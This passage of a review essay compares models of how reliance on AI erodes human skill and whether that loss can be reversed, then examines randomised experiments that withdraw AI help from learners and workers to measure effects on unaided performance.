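Caosun and Aral reserve the word "trap" for cases in which the worker's lifetime total, judged by the worker's own discount rate, is lower than it would have been without AI. Workers who choose for themselves and plan ahead correctly never fall into the trap, because they could have chosen not to use AI. It can occur only if whoever decides has different interests from the worker. If a manager who expects to leave in about three years sets the policy, with a discount rate of 0.33, the same formula gives u = 0.26. In this example the worker loses out whenever u is above 0.25, so the manager's choice puts them just inside the trap, with a lifetime total of 9.97 instead of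 10. This small loss would be larger if the worker valued the skill for other reasons, such as being able to change employer.

In this model, reliance can reinforce itself when β is below 1, because the AI then helps less skilled people more. When β is above 1, people who lose skill get less out of the AI and so use it less. If the reinforcing effect is strong enough, workers split into two groups. In Caosun and Aral's example, skill ranges from 0 to 5, and anyone who starts below about 1.67 eventually loses all their skill, while anyone who starts above it reaches 5. That threshold applies to people who put no weight on future skill. People who planned ahead would use less AI at every skill level, so the example probably overstates how many would lose all their skill.

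Even workers who have lost all their skill can return. With κ = 0.1, as in that example, about four years without AI would raise a worker's skill from zero to above 1.67. If they then got the AI back, they would use it less and less. A shorter break would also raise their skill, but they would lose it again once they got the AI back.

People can split into high-skill and low-skill groups without anyone being stuck in either. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, also find that such a split can occur, and that more AI assistance can lower output. But in their model individuals keep moving between skill levels, at rates that depend on their effort. A snapshot showing two groups of workers is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, unless the same people stay in the same group.

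### When reliance follows performance

The people in Caosun and Aral's model look far ahead. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, assume something less demanding and more familiar: people use AI more when it has been doing better than they have. Skill runs from 0 to 1 and follows

dS/dt = S(1 − S)[(1 − u)(1 − S) − ΔuS]

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. In the square brackets, (1 − u)(1 − S) is the gain from practising and ΔuS is the loss from handing work over. The factor S(1 − S) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

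Suppose first that u never changes, perhaps because a school fixes how much AI its pupils may use. At very low skill the bracket is positive, so skill rises. At very high skill it is negative, so skill falls. In between, the bracket declines in a straight line and crosses zero only once, at

S = (1 − u)/(1 − u + Δu)

So fixed reliance can lower skill a great deal, but everyone who starts with some skill and has the same fixed reliance ends at the same level. With Δ = 2, pupils who use AI for 30% of their work end up at about 0.54, whether they started as beginners or near the top.

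Now let reliance change:

du/dt = r·u(1 − u)[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

Here A is the AI's skill on the same scale and r is how quickly people adjust. The squared terms measure how far the person and the AI each fall short of perfect work. Reliance grows when the person is worse than the AI, because the bracket is then positive, and shrinks when the person is better.

The model now has two stable outcomes, full skill with no reliance and no skill with full reliance. Between them is an unstable balance point. If A = 0.5 and Δ = 2, it lies at a skill of 0.5 and a reliance of one third. At that point the person and the AI perform equally well, and practice exactly offsets forgetting. If the person becomes slightly better, they use the AI less, practise more and improve further. If they become slightly worse, the reverse happens. A boundary through this point separates the combinations of skill and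 reliance that lead to full skill from those that lead to full reliance. Beginners are most at risk, because at low skill even modest reliance leads to full reliance.

The better the AI, the less a user can rely on it and still end up fully skilled. Consider someone with a skill of 0.5 who gives the AI a quarter of their work. If the AI's skill is also 0.5, the boundary is at a reliance of one third, so this person ends up fully skilled. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the point of balance moves to a skill of 0.8 and a reliance of 11%. The boundary never slopes downwards as skill increases, so at a skill of 0.5 it is at most 11%, and the same person ends up with no skill. The better AI outperforms them for longer, and they stop practising before they can overtake it.

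If the AI is removed, u is zero and the skill equation becomes dS/dt = S(1 − S)². This is positive for any skill between 0 and 1, so everyone recovers except a person with no skill at all. Reaching half of full skill takes 3.1 units of time from a skill of 0.1 and 5.6 from 0.01, so starting with a tenth of the skill less than doubles the time. People who go back to handing over nearly everything once the AI is available again can lose the skill a second time, because for anyone short of perfect skill, heavy enough reliance falls on the side of the boundary where skill is lost.

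Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out worse than the AI always ends up doing worse with it than without it, even if they finish in the high-skill group. This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that anyone who keeps practising approaches perfect skill and so eventually overtakes any imperfect AI. That is false for many people and many tasks, and someone who would never have overtaken the AI may produce better work by relying on it indefinitely. The split between high-skill and low-skill outcomes is more robust. It also appeared when Huang and Vishnoi let people misjudge the AI, gave them several skills, or let them learn something from reading its answers, though in the last case the low outcome was some skill rather than none.

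### Why a whole population may not return

People also decide whether to use AI by looking at how others are getting on. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which each person either works alone or uses AI. Working alone earns a person their own skill, S, which is at most 1. Using AI earns b, whatever the person's skill. Skill changes as follows:

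- working alone: dS/dt = λ(1 − S)
- using AI: dS/dt = −λS

where λ is the speed of both relearning and erosion. From time to time, at an average rate λ_R, each person compares their earnings with those of someone chosen at random. They may then copy what that person does, and are somewhat more likely to if the other person earns more.

A population of experts takes up AI when b, the payoff to a single AI user among them, is greater than 1, the payoff to everyone else. People therefore copy the AI user only if using AI really has a higher payoff than expert work.

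The way back is much harder. Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, and one person tries working alone. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. The holdout earns almost nothing at first and improves with practice, but keeps meeting AI users and may go back to AI at any time. The population returns to working alone only if each holdout wins over more than one other person, on average, before giving up. That happens when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b. When earnings have only a weak influence on copying, this average is easy to work out:

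1. Everyone the holdout meets uses AI, and about half of these meetings end in copying. So the holdout gives up at a rate of λ_R/2.
2. After practising for a time t, the holdout's skill is 1 − e^(−λt).
3. Averaging this skill over the time that holdouts last gives λ/(λ + λ_R/2).
4. If ρ stands for 2λ/λ_R, which compares the speed of relearning with how often people switch, the average is ρ/(1 + ρ).

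So the population returns only if b is below ρ/(1 + ρ). At Lambiotte's default settings, λ is a fifth of λ_R, which makes ρ equal to 0.4 and the threshold about 0.29. If people reconsider about once a week, a holdout lasts two weeks on average, while getting most of the skill back takes five weeks or more, so most holdouts give up before they regain much skill. The default settings give earnings a stronger influence on copying than this formula assumes, so the worst holdouts give up soonest and those who remain are a little better. This raises the threshold to 0.32.

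Experts therefore adopt AI only when its output is worth more than their own, but people who rely on it return to working without it only when its output is worth less than a third of an expert's. A population stuck at b = 0.6 produces 40% less than it would if everyone were skilled, and nobody who tries to stop relying on AI does well enough for others to copy them.

The speed of relearning determines whether return is possible. A holdout starts with no skill, and how quickly they lost it doesn't affect how they do now. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the return threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49, but changing the speed of erosion did not change the threshold.

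The speed of erosion matters when the population could still go either way. With b at 0.6 and erosion at its default speed, the tipping point is 59% of people using AI, assuming their skills have had time to adjust. It rises to 71% if erosion is half as fast and falls to 48% if it is twice as fast. When erosion is fast, more of the people working alone are out of practice because they recently returned from using AI, which makes working alone look worse to everyone else.

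Whether a population gives up AI depends on who has the skill, as well as on the number of AI users and the average level of skill. In one set of simulations, every population started with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6, yet some gave up AI completely and others adopted it completely. The skill of people who worked without AI affected the outcome about three times as much as the skill of AI users, whose ability was fading and invisible to anyone deciding whom to copy. A profession could therefore look safe because its members are still skilled on average, even though most of that skill belongs to people who no longer use it.

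Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices. The benefit b jumped from 0.6, where most people worked alone, to 1.2 and later returned to 0.6. When the advantage lasted 15 units of time, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed with AI afterwards. At 16 units 30% stayed, and at 17 all of them stayed. If people reconsider weekly, 17 units is about four months. The exact figure means little because it depends on the settings. With less random experimenting, for example, the changeover came at about 24 units. The sharpness of the change is more interesting, because someone watching the population in the fifteenth week would have had little warning of it.

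If AI disappears from this model, everyone practises and recovers their skill. Starting from no skill, they take about five weeks to get above 0.6. If AI then came back at its old value of 0.6, people would already be earning more without it, and most would have no reason to take it up again. Most of the lock-in in this model comes from people having to leave one at a time. A shared break of five weeks would end it, which individual holdouts could not do at any value of b above 0.32.

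That conclusion depends on how people in the model make decisions. They copy successful people without asking whether they could do the same, so an AI user who copies a skilled person working without AI earns only what their own faded skill can produce. They also never plan ahead. A person who understood that five bad weeks would lead to years of better work might put up with them. People usually have some idea that practice will help, so the model probably exaggerates how often they give up. But few employers would accept five weeks of almost no output.

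The return threshold can also rise if AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI. Frigerio and colleagues include this effect, which they call crowding. When everyone uses similar AI tools, their work becomes alike and each piece is worth less, so working without AI becomes more attractive. If crowding is strong enough, the two outcomes merge into one, in which some people use AI and others don't. Frigerio and colleagues also find that widespread AI use is harder to reverse when the AI produces more varied work, because variety benefits users and removes one reason some of them would have stopped.

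### When relearning needs remaining skill

In Lambiotte's model a person with no skill relearns fastest, because they have the most to gain from practice. Park and colleagues' assumption that skill grows back from what is left is nearly the opposite. Their equation is

dS/dt = a(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − u) − fSu

where a is the speed of learning, f is the speed of forgetting and ε is a small number, normally 0.01, standing for what someone could learn with no skill to build on. Reliance follows

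du/dt = g(A − S)u(1 − u) + hu²(1 − u)

where A is again the AI's skill, g is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI and themselves, and h is how strongly they follow one another.

Removing the AI makes u zero, which leaves dS/dt = a(S + ε)(1 − S). If ε were zero, a person with no skill would never regain any. With ε at 0.01 they do recover, but very slowly at first. Park and colleagues say that reaching half of full skill would take about 2,000 units of time, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

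Park and colleagues' equation does not support the figure of 2,000. With their values of a = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, going from zero to half of full skill takes about 92 time units. Even if learning stayed at its slow initial pace instead of speeding up as skill returns, it would take only 1,000. Elsewhere in the same paper they give 78 units, which is the equation's result for someone who starts with 1% of full skill. Caosun and Aral's equation with the same learning speed gives 14. Making relearning depend on remaining skill therefore makes recovery between six and seven times slower, but the loss is still far from permanent.

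Recovery time depends heavily on ε, which probably differs between people and institutions. Park and colleagues find that recovery from 1% takes 28 units instead of 78 if ε is 0.25, a value they associate with what individuals retain from past learning. They use 0.01 for the loss of a skill by a whole institution. It seems right that ε is higher for individuals, since they can usually still find a teacher.

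Park and colleagues' best-known result is that human skill collapses when AI skill exceeds a threshold of about 0.85. In their simulations, people's average skill was above 0.80 as long as the AI's was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 when the AI's reached 0.85 and 0.16 when the AI's reached 0.90.

There are several reasons to doubt the 0.85 threshold. The equations have no threshold there, and a fully skilled population that does not use AI remains stable in them until the AI's skill reaches 1. The figure comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, where results changed fastest at an AI skill of 0.85 and random variation pushed some people into dependence early. Those people also started with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is one of the first that is clearly better than most of them, and the threshold may partly reflect that starting point. Varying the speeds of learning and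 forgetting, the social pressure and the range of tasks that AI can do moved the threshold only between about 0.82 and 0.92, but this does not show whether a more skilled population would have had the same threshold.

The calibration also rests on little data. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in education, medicine, navigation and aviation from one figure each. One adjustable number can always match one data point, so the four matches do not test the model, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The aviation figure comes from a study in which 38% of pilots failed some basic tasks. The calibration treats this as a 38% fall in skill, but the share of pilots who failed does not measure how much skill they lost. Park and colleagues also report that forgetting speeds differ about 25-fold between fields, but they compare rates per session, per week and per month without converting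 them to a common unit. Per month, the medical rate is more than 40 times the aviation rate.

A larger test used 102 average mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits these scores well. However, the measure of reliance was the share of each country's population using the internet, and nearly all the scores came from before chatbots were in wide use. Many other things changed in those countries as the internet spread. The test also took reliance as given and used only the equation for skill. The threshold arises from skill and reliance affecting each other, and the paper has no data on that interaction. Park and colleagues rightly call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, which is a good reason not to base rules on the number.

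### When shared knowledge runs down

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens to shared knowledge when people use AI. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as the condition of one patient. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. The doctor's reward comes from treating the patient well, so the contribution to general knowledge is a by-product. If an AI system supplies the specific advice, the doctor makes less effort and adds less to general knowledge.

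General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is how precise it is now, its precision in the next period is given by

1/X_next = 1/(X + cE) + Σ²

where E is everyone's total effort, c is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods.

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by 4%. To see why, suppose knowledge is already scarce and falls to a quarter of its level. The reward for effort falls by about half, because specific facts are less useful to people who understand less. With an elasticity of 4, halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth, and the effort needed to keep the remaining knowledge up to date also falls to a sixteenth, so the two balance. If effort responds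 more strongly, people do too little to maintain what is left and it shrinks towards nothing, but if effort responds less strongly, any surviving knowledge grows back.

If the elasticity of effort is below 4, removing the AI always restores general knowledge, but above 4 it does so only if enough knowledge is left. Otherwise, knowledge keeps disappearing even without AI, because so little is known that learning is no longer worth the effort. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the real elasticity, and at 4 effort would already be responding strongly. They point out that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less elastic. Those standards would protect shared knowledge even if trainees considered some of the work unnecessary.

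The main weakness of the basic model is its assumption that only people produce general knowledge. AI already produces some where a computer can check the results, as in formal mathematical proof. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that total collapse is impossible if AI adds even a small steady flow of new knowledge. Society can still settle at a low level of knowledge, and better personal advice from AI still lowers that level, but this is much less alarming than the result in the paper's title. The extension leaves open how much of the lost knowledge AI could replace in fields such as medicine or law, where checking an answer is slow.

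### What would make returning easier

The most common proposal is a practice quota, which requires people to do some share of their work without AI. Park and colleagues report that a quota of 20% preserves 92% more skill in their simulation, but this raises skill only from 0.16 to 0.31, and it takes a quota of 40% to get just above half. The other models are no more encouraging. People who give the AI all the work outside a 20% quota end up with 20% of their potential skill in Caosun and Aral's model, and with 11% in Huang and Vishnoi's when Δ is 2.

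A small quota could still make returning much easier. In Park and colleagues' equation, someone at a skill level of 0.16 needs about 32 units of time without AI to regain half of full skill, while someone at 0.31 needs about 16. A hospital with a 20% quota therefore could not count on its staff to take over immediately, but the quota might halve the time they would need to prepare.

Quotas look most useful for beginners. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, early practice can move a learner across the boundary, after which they choose to rely on AI less. Caosun and Aral likewise suggest that firms let junior staff build basic skills before giving them AI. A year of practice at the start of a career could therefore help more than the same amount spread over the following decade, if it takes the learner across the boundary.

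For people who have already lost the skill, Lambiotte's results favour help with relearning over attempts to slow the loss. Training for returners raises the threshold at which a population can go back. Tools that keep their users mentally engaged slow the loss, so a temporary advantage must last longer to lock a population in, but Lambiotte expects these tools to leave the return threshold unchanged. Financial support might also help holdouts, since they give up when their earnings compare badly with those of AI users. Lambiotte did not simulate this, but paying returners while they retrain would keep them working alone for longer, and the threshold depends on how long they do so.

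The remedy also depends on who is choosing. Caosun and Aral argue that warning people about skill loss will not stop it, because in their model people already know about it and adopt AI anyway. If the cause is managers who focus on the short term, it makes more sense to tie part of their pay to how skilled their staff are some years later. Aouad and colleagues suggest remedial training and deliberate friction in AI tools to keep people making an effort. Friction suits people who use AI without thinking, but it would do little for workers who can't meet their targets without AI.

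Acemoglu and colleagues propose the most drastic measure, suppressing personalised AI advice until shared knowledge has recovered and then allowing it only up to a certain accuracy. Patients would get worse advice in the meantime. That is a very large sacrifice to make on the basis of a model that uses no data, especially as the ban would fail if knowledge had already fallen too far.

### Which assumptions make the loss permanent

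The table compares what happens if the AI disappears with what happens if it later returns unchanged.

| Model | If the AI disappears | If the AI then returns | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caosun and Aral, AI helps everyone equally | Skill recovers | People use it as much as before | None; illustrative values |
| Caosun and Aral, AI helps the less skilled more | Skill recovers, even from zero | When workers split into two groups, those who have passed the boundary stay independent | None; illustrative values |
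| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill recovers from any level above zero | Depends on skill and on old habits | None; made-up data to show the method |
| Lambiotte | Skill recovers, even from zero | Most people stay independent if their skill now earns more than AI does | None |
| Park and colleagues | Skill recovers slowly, or never from zero if ε is zero | Depends on skill and on old habits | One figure for each of four fields, and school test scores |
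| Acemoglu and colleagues | Knowledge recovers, unless effort is very elastic and too little is left | Depends on how much has recovered and how accurate the AI is | None |

An ability can be lost permanently, so that even removing the AI does not help, only if relearning it depends on how much of it remains. Park and colleagues multiply learning by current skill, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that effort yields less when less is known. This dependence is a reasonable assumption for a community that has lost its teachers and textbooks, but a poor one for an individual who can still learn from other people. The models that leave it out all allow full recovery.

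Lock-in while the AI remains available can arise under much weaker conditions: people use AI more when they are less skilled than it, and lose skill when they use it. Both conditions seem plausible for many kinds of work, but together they don't guarantee lock-in, because crowding or greater benefits from AI for skilled users can cancel the effect. When Lambiotte let AI users earn more if they were more skilled, the range of benefits that produced two stable outcomes shrank from 0.24 to as little as 0.05.

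Some of the apparent lock-in also comes from a mathematical simplification that gives everyone the population's average skill. Under this assumption, one person who gives up AI can't become more skilled than the rest, and without crowding, the population never returns as long as AI has any value. When Lambiotte tracked each person's skill separately, return became possible at the default settings whenever b was below 0.32, and at higher values of b when people kept their choices for longer.

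Nobody has yet fitted any of these models to data on people who used AI, stopped and were later free to start again. Even the rates at which skill fades and returns are uncertain. Caosun and Aral's example uses a half-life of 2.3 years for both, while Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting weeks to months for cognitive skills. Using the shorter estimate would cut the predicted recovery time from years to a month or so. Lambiotte points out that studies of earlier technologies often measured how much people failed to learn, and more rarely how much existing skill they lost. Predicting whether people can return requires both measurements, along with the speed at which they relearn.

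## Experiments that take AI help away from learners and workers

Most of the models in the previous section assume that people who hand work to AI become worse at doing it alone. Several research teams have checked this with randomised withdrawal tests, in which they choose at random who has AI for a task, then give everyone the same test without it. A difference in scores too large to be luck should therefore come from having had the AI.

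Lower scores among AI users can still be hard to interpret, because the people without AI spend the first part of the experiment practising. The AI users may have lost skill (deskilling), or they may have kept the skill they started with while the others improved, which is a small-scale version of never-skilling. They may also just be less willing to keep trying.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and the AI group had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without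 warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

The second experiment repeated this with 11 practice problems. The third used reading comprehension questions like those in American college entrance exams, with five for practice and three for the test.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
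|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

(The project's web page, also by Liu and colleagues, gives 73% instead of 74%.)

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment is probably too large. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers. Including those who failed an attention check, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with three easy problems before anyone had AI. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared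 when the assistant did, in case the sudden change on the screen had put people off. This time they dropped about an eighth of each group, and the gap was 6 points.

Skipped problems counted as wrong, which explains part of the gap. But the AI group also did worse on the fraction problems they attempted, getting about 71% right in the first experiment against 83% for the others, and 79% against 83% in the second. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance in the second experiment, but not in the other two.

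Liu and colleagues paid people the same amount however many problems they solved. Because skipping a problem didn't reduce their pay, skipping is a good measure of whether people were willing to make an effort. It is a weaker guide to what an accountant would do after losing AI the day before a deadline.

Missed practice could account for much of the fall in fraction scores. The people without AI had just done a dozen similar problems by themselves and seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem. Someone who had asked the AI for the answer during practice might be working it out for the first time in the test.

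That explanation fits the reading experiment less well. Five practice questions are unlikely to improve an adult's reading much, yet the gap was 13 points. The AI group skipped far more often, either by pressing the skip button or by answering in under five seconds, which the researchers counted as a skip because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The result looks more like lower effort than a difference in skill.

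Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so that working alone feels slower than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't measure either. Everyone took the test immediately, so the results don't show how long the unwillingness to try lasted.

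### Missing the practice

A school experiment gives clearer evidence of people failing to learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) describes the experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. About 50 classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students did practice problems and took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades, so unlike Liu and colleagues' volunteers, they had a reason to try.

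The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group used only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third group had a guided tutor that used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given the tutor correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

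| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the classes without AI, the unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 5 marks out of 100. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores. The margin of error for the tutor's effect on the exam runs from about 3 marks worse to 2 marks better, so a small loss is possible. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought the tutor had more than doubled what students could do.

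The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but its errors don't seem to explain why students who used it did worse on the exam. Bastani and colleagues tested this by asking it each practice problem ten times. Where it often reasoned wrongly, students did worse on that practice problem, but they didn't do detectably worse on the matching exam problem than other chatbot users. If they had been studying the faulty solutions, the errors should have carried over into the exam. Students also seemed to miss the chatbot's arithmetic errors as readily as its reasoning errors, though they should have been able to catch the arithmetic. Most likely, they copied the answers without reading them closely. Their most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", which fits this explanation.

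Unlike the chatbot, the guided tutor was accurate and held back the answer. The evidence on copying suggests that holding back the answer mattered more, but the experiment didn't test the two changes separately.

This result is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. Each session had only one exam, at the end, so it can't show whether any student left knowing less than when they arrived. More likely, students who copied answers gained less from the practice. The exam also came within the same 90 minutes as the practice. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that much more work was needed on long-term learning (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

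Working adults can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Both groups had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

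The programmers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and those without it about 65%. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

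None of the programmers knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose, which makes this a fairly pure case of never-skilling. More than half had at least seven years' experience, and in that group too, those without AI did better on average. Experienced professionals can apparently fail to learn a new tool in much the same way as students. The study comes from Anthropic, an AI company with its own coding products, which says in its summary that the quiz may not predict longer-term skill.

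Keeping people off AI was surprisingly difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, 25% still did, and some people used it on the quiz. The researchers then switched to another recruitment site and watched screen recordings. Liu and colleagues mostly relied on asking people not to use other tools, though they also required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use. If some of their volunteers cheated on the test, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on which group cheated more.

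### Answers, hints and explanations

Average results can hide large differences in how people use AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI group into six styles of use.

| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
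| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average programmer without AI, and finished slightly sooner. Those who kept sending their errors to the AI were the slowest and learned the least. But these groups are tiny, and the top score of 86% comes from two people.

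Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 308 people who had AI in their second experiment. The 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the 77% solved and 7% skipped by people who never had AI.

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less able or less interested from the start, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe. The remaining 12% of the group are good evidence that such differences matter. They had the AI but said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who had no AI at all. Since both groups worked without AI, not using it can't explain the difference. The people who ignored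 an assistant that the instructions had encouraged them to use were probably better at fractions or more determined.

Liu and colleagues answer that the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but three easy problems can't reveal much. They also point out that people who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on those opening problems, while people without AI stayed level. This drop doesn't show that they lost skill, because the opening problems each took one step and two of the three test problems took more. It shows that people who had copied answers didn't keep up with the harder problems, while people who had practised did.

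An experiment with logic puzzles shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 American graduates puzzles that involved ordering six objects from five clues. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could get help from an "AI", and then alone again after a short break. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object. The researchers randomly assigned who had the button and whether each use cost a small or somewhat larger part of their bonus, but participants chose whether to press it. Of the 82 people with the button, 33 never used it.

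Comparing people by what they chose makes AI look harmful. Those who asked for help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute working alone, against 3.86 for everyone who had not asked, including those with no button. Comparing the groups that chance created gives a weaker result:

- All three groups were equally accurate in the final round.
- The group with cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 seconds for the group with no help and 87 for the group with expensive help.
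- Everyone got faster overall, with the cheap-help group improving by 1.32 correct objects per minute and the no-help group by 1.95. That difference does not pass the usual test for ruling out chance.

Cheap help may have slowed people's learning, but it didn't leave them worse than when they began. They also showed no sign of trying less hard, perhaps because they were paid for each puzzle they solved in the last round.

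Wu and colleagues also looked at how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent more of the time thinking alone improved a little more, while the number of times they pressed the button made no difference once initial ability was taken into account. This matches the pattern in the programming study and has the same weakness, since people chose how long to think. The estimate for thinking time is also only just distinguishable from zero.

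None of the trials covered in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) randomised how people used an AI once they had it. Researchers can randomise the tool's design, though. Bastani and colleagues did this, and their trial is the best available evidence that getting answers directly makes people learn less. But a student can still use a hint-giving tool thoughtlessly, or question everything a chatbot writes.

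### Experiments that found no harm

Using AI doesn't always lower people's performance after they lose access to it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people did a follow-up exercise after losing an AI assistant. People with more education did no worse than if they had never had the assistant, and people with less education did slightly better. The experiment measured only short-run effects.

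Contractor and Reyes found a larger benefit in a 2026 experiment that Fan summarises. They gave some of 211 participants access to an assistant, then tested everyone without it under supervision. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Again, participants had chosen how to use the assistant.

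AI can also teach people while they do all the work themselves. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan also describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts and advised them. They had little to copy, because the task itself was to practise. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

These results make it hard to give a single figure for AI's effect on unaided performance. In most of the harmful cases, the AI could supply the finished answer and people had a reason to take it, such as a time limit or a lack of interest in fractions. But Contractor and Reyes's participants could also have taken finished text, and on average they still did better.

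AI use also often has no lasting effect on people's skills. Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, studied consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The consultants could do more with the AI but lost the extra ability when they lost access, so Wiles and colleagues compared it to an exoskeleton. A consultant in that position depends on the AI but has lost no skill by using it, unless they would otherwise have learned data science.

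### Tests after a delay

Testing people immediately after removing the assistant can underestimate their ability if losing it has disoriented them. It can also overestimate how much they have learned, because someone who does well may be repeating an explanation they will forget within days.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates who were learning about AI to study with or without ChatGPT. They took a surprise test 45 days after the assignment, the longest delay in these experiments. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85, according to ScienceAlert. A bad mood at losing the chatbot can't explain this gap.

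A score after 45 days does not by itself show whether students learned less in the first place or learned as much but forgot it sooner. Learning less would be never-skilling, but forgetting sooner has much the same practical result, since the students would still need to study the material again. Either way, the score measures knowledge of one topic, and people can forget facts about a subject and still be able to learn it.

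In the two delayed results, Barcaui's students did worse for having had AI, while Contractor and Reyes's participants did better. The trials differed in their delays, their tasks and probably how people used the AI. With only one trial on each side, it would be unwise to attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences. Both trials show that an effect can outlast the session, so the immediate results can't all be dismissed as a passing reaction to losing the tool.

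### Whether people then choose more AI

None of the experiments offered everyone the AI again afterward, so none tested whether people who did worse without it then used it more. Liu and colleagues took the AI away and ended the session three problems later. Shen and Tamkin stopped after the quiz and a survey, and Wu and colleagues stopped after the last set of puzzles and a survey. Barcaui's delayed test measured what students remembered, and Contractor and Reyes's measured how well people performed, but neither result shows whether participants had since come to use AI more.

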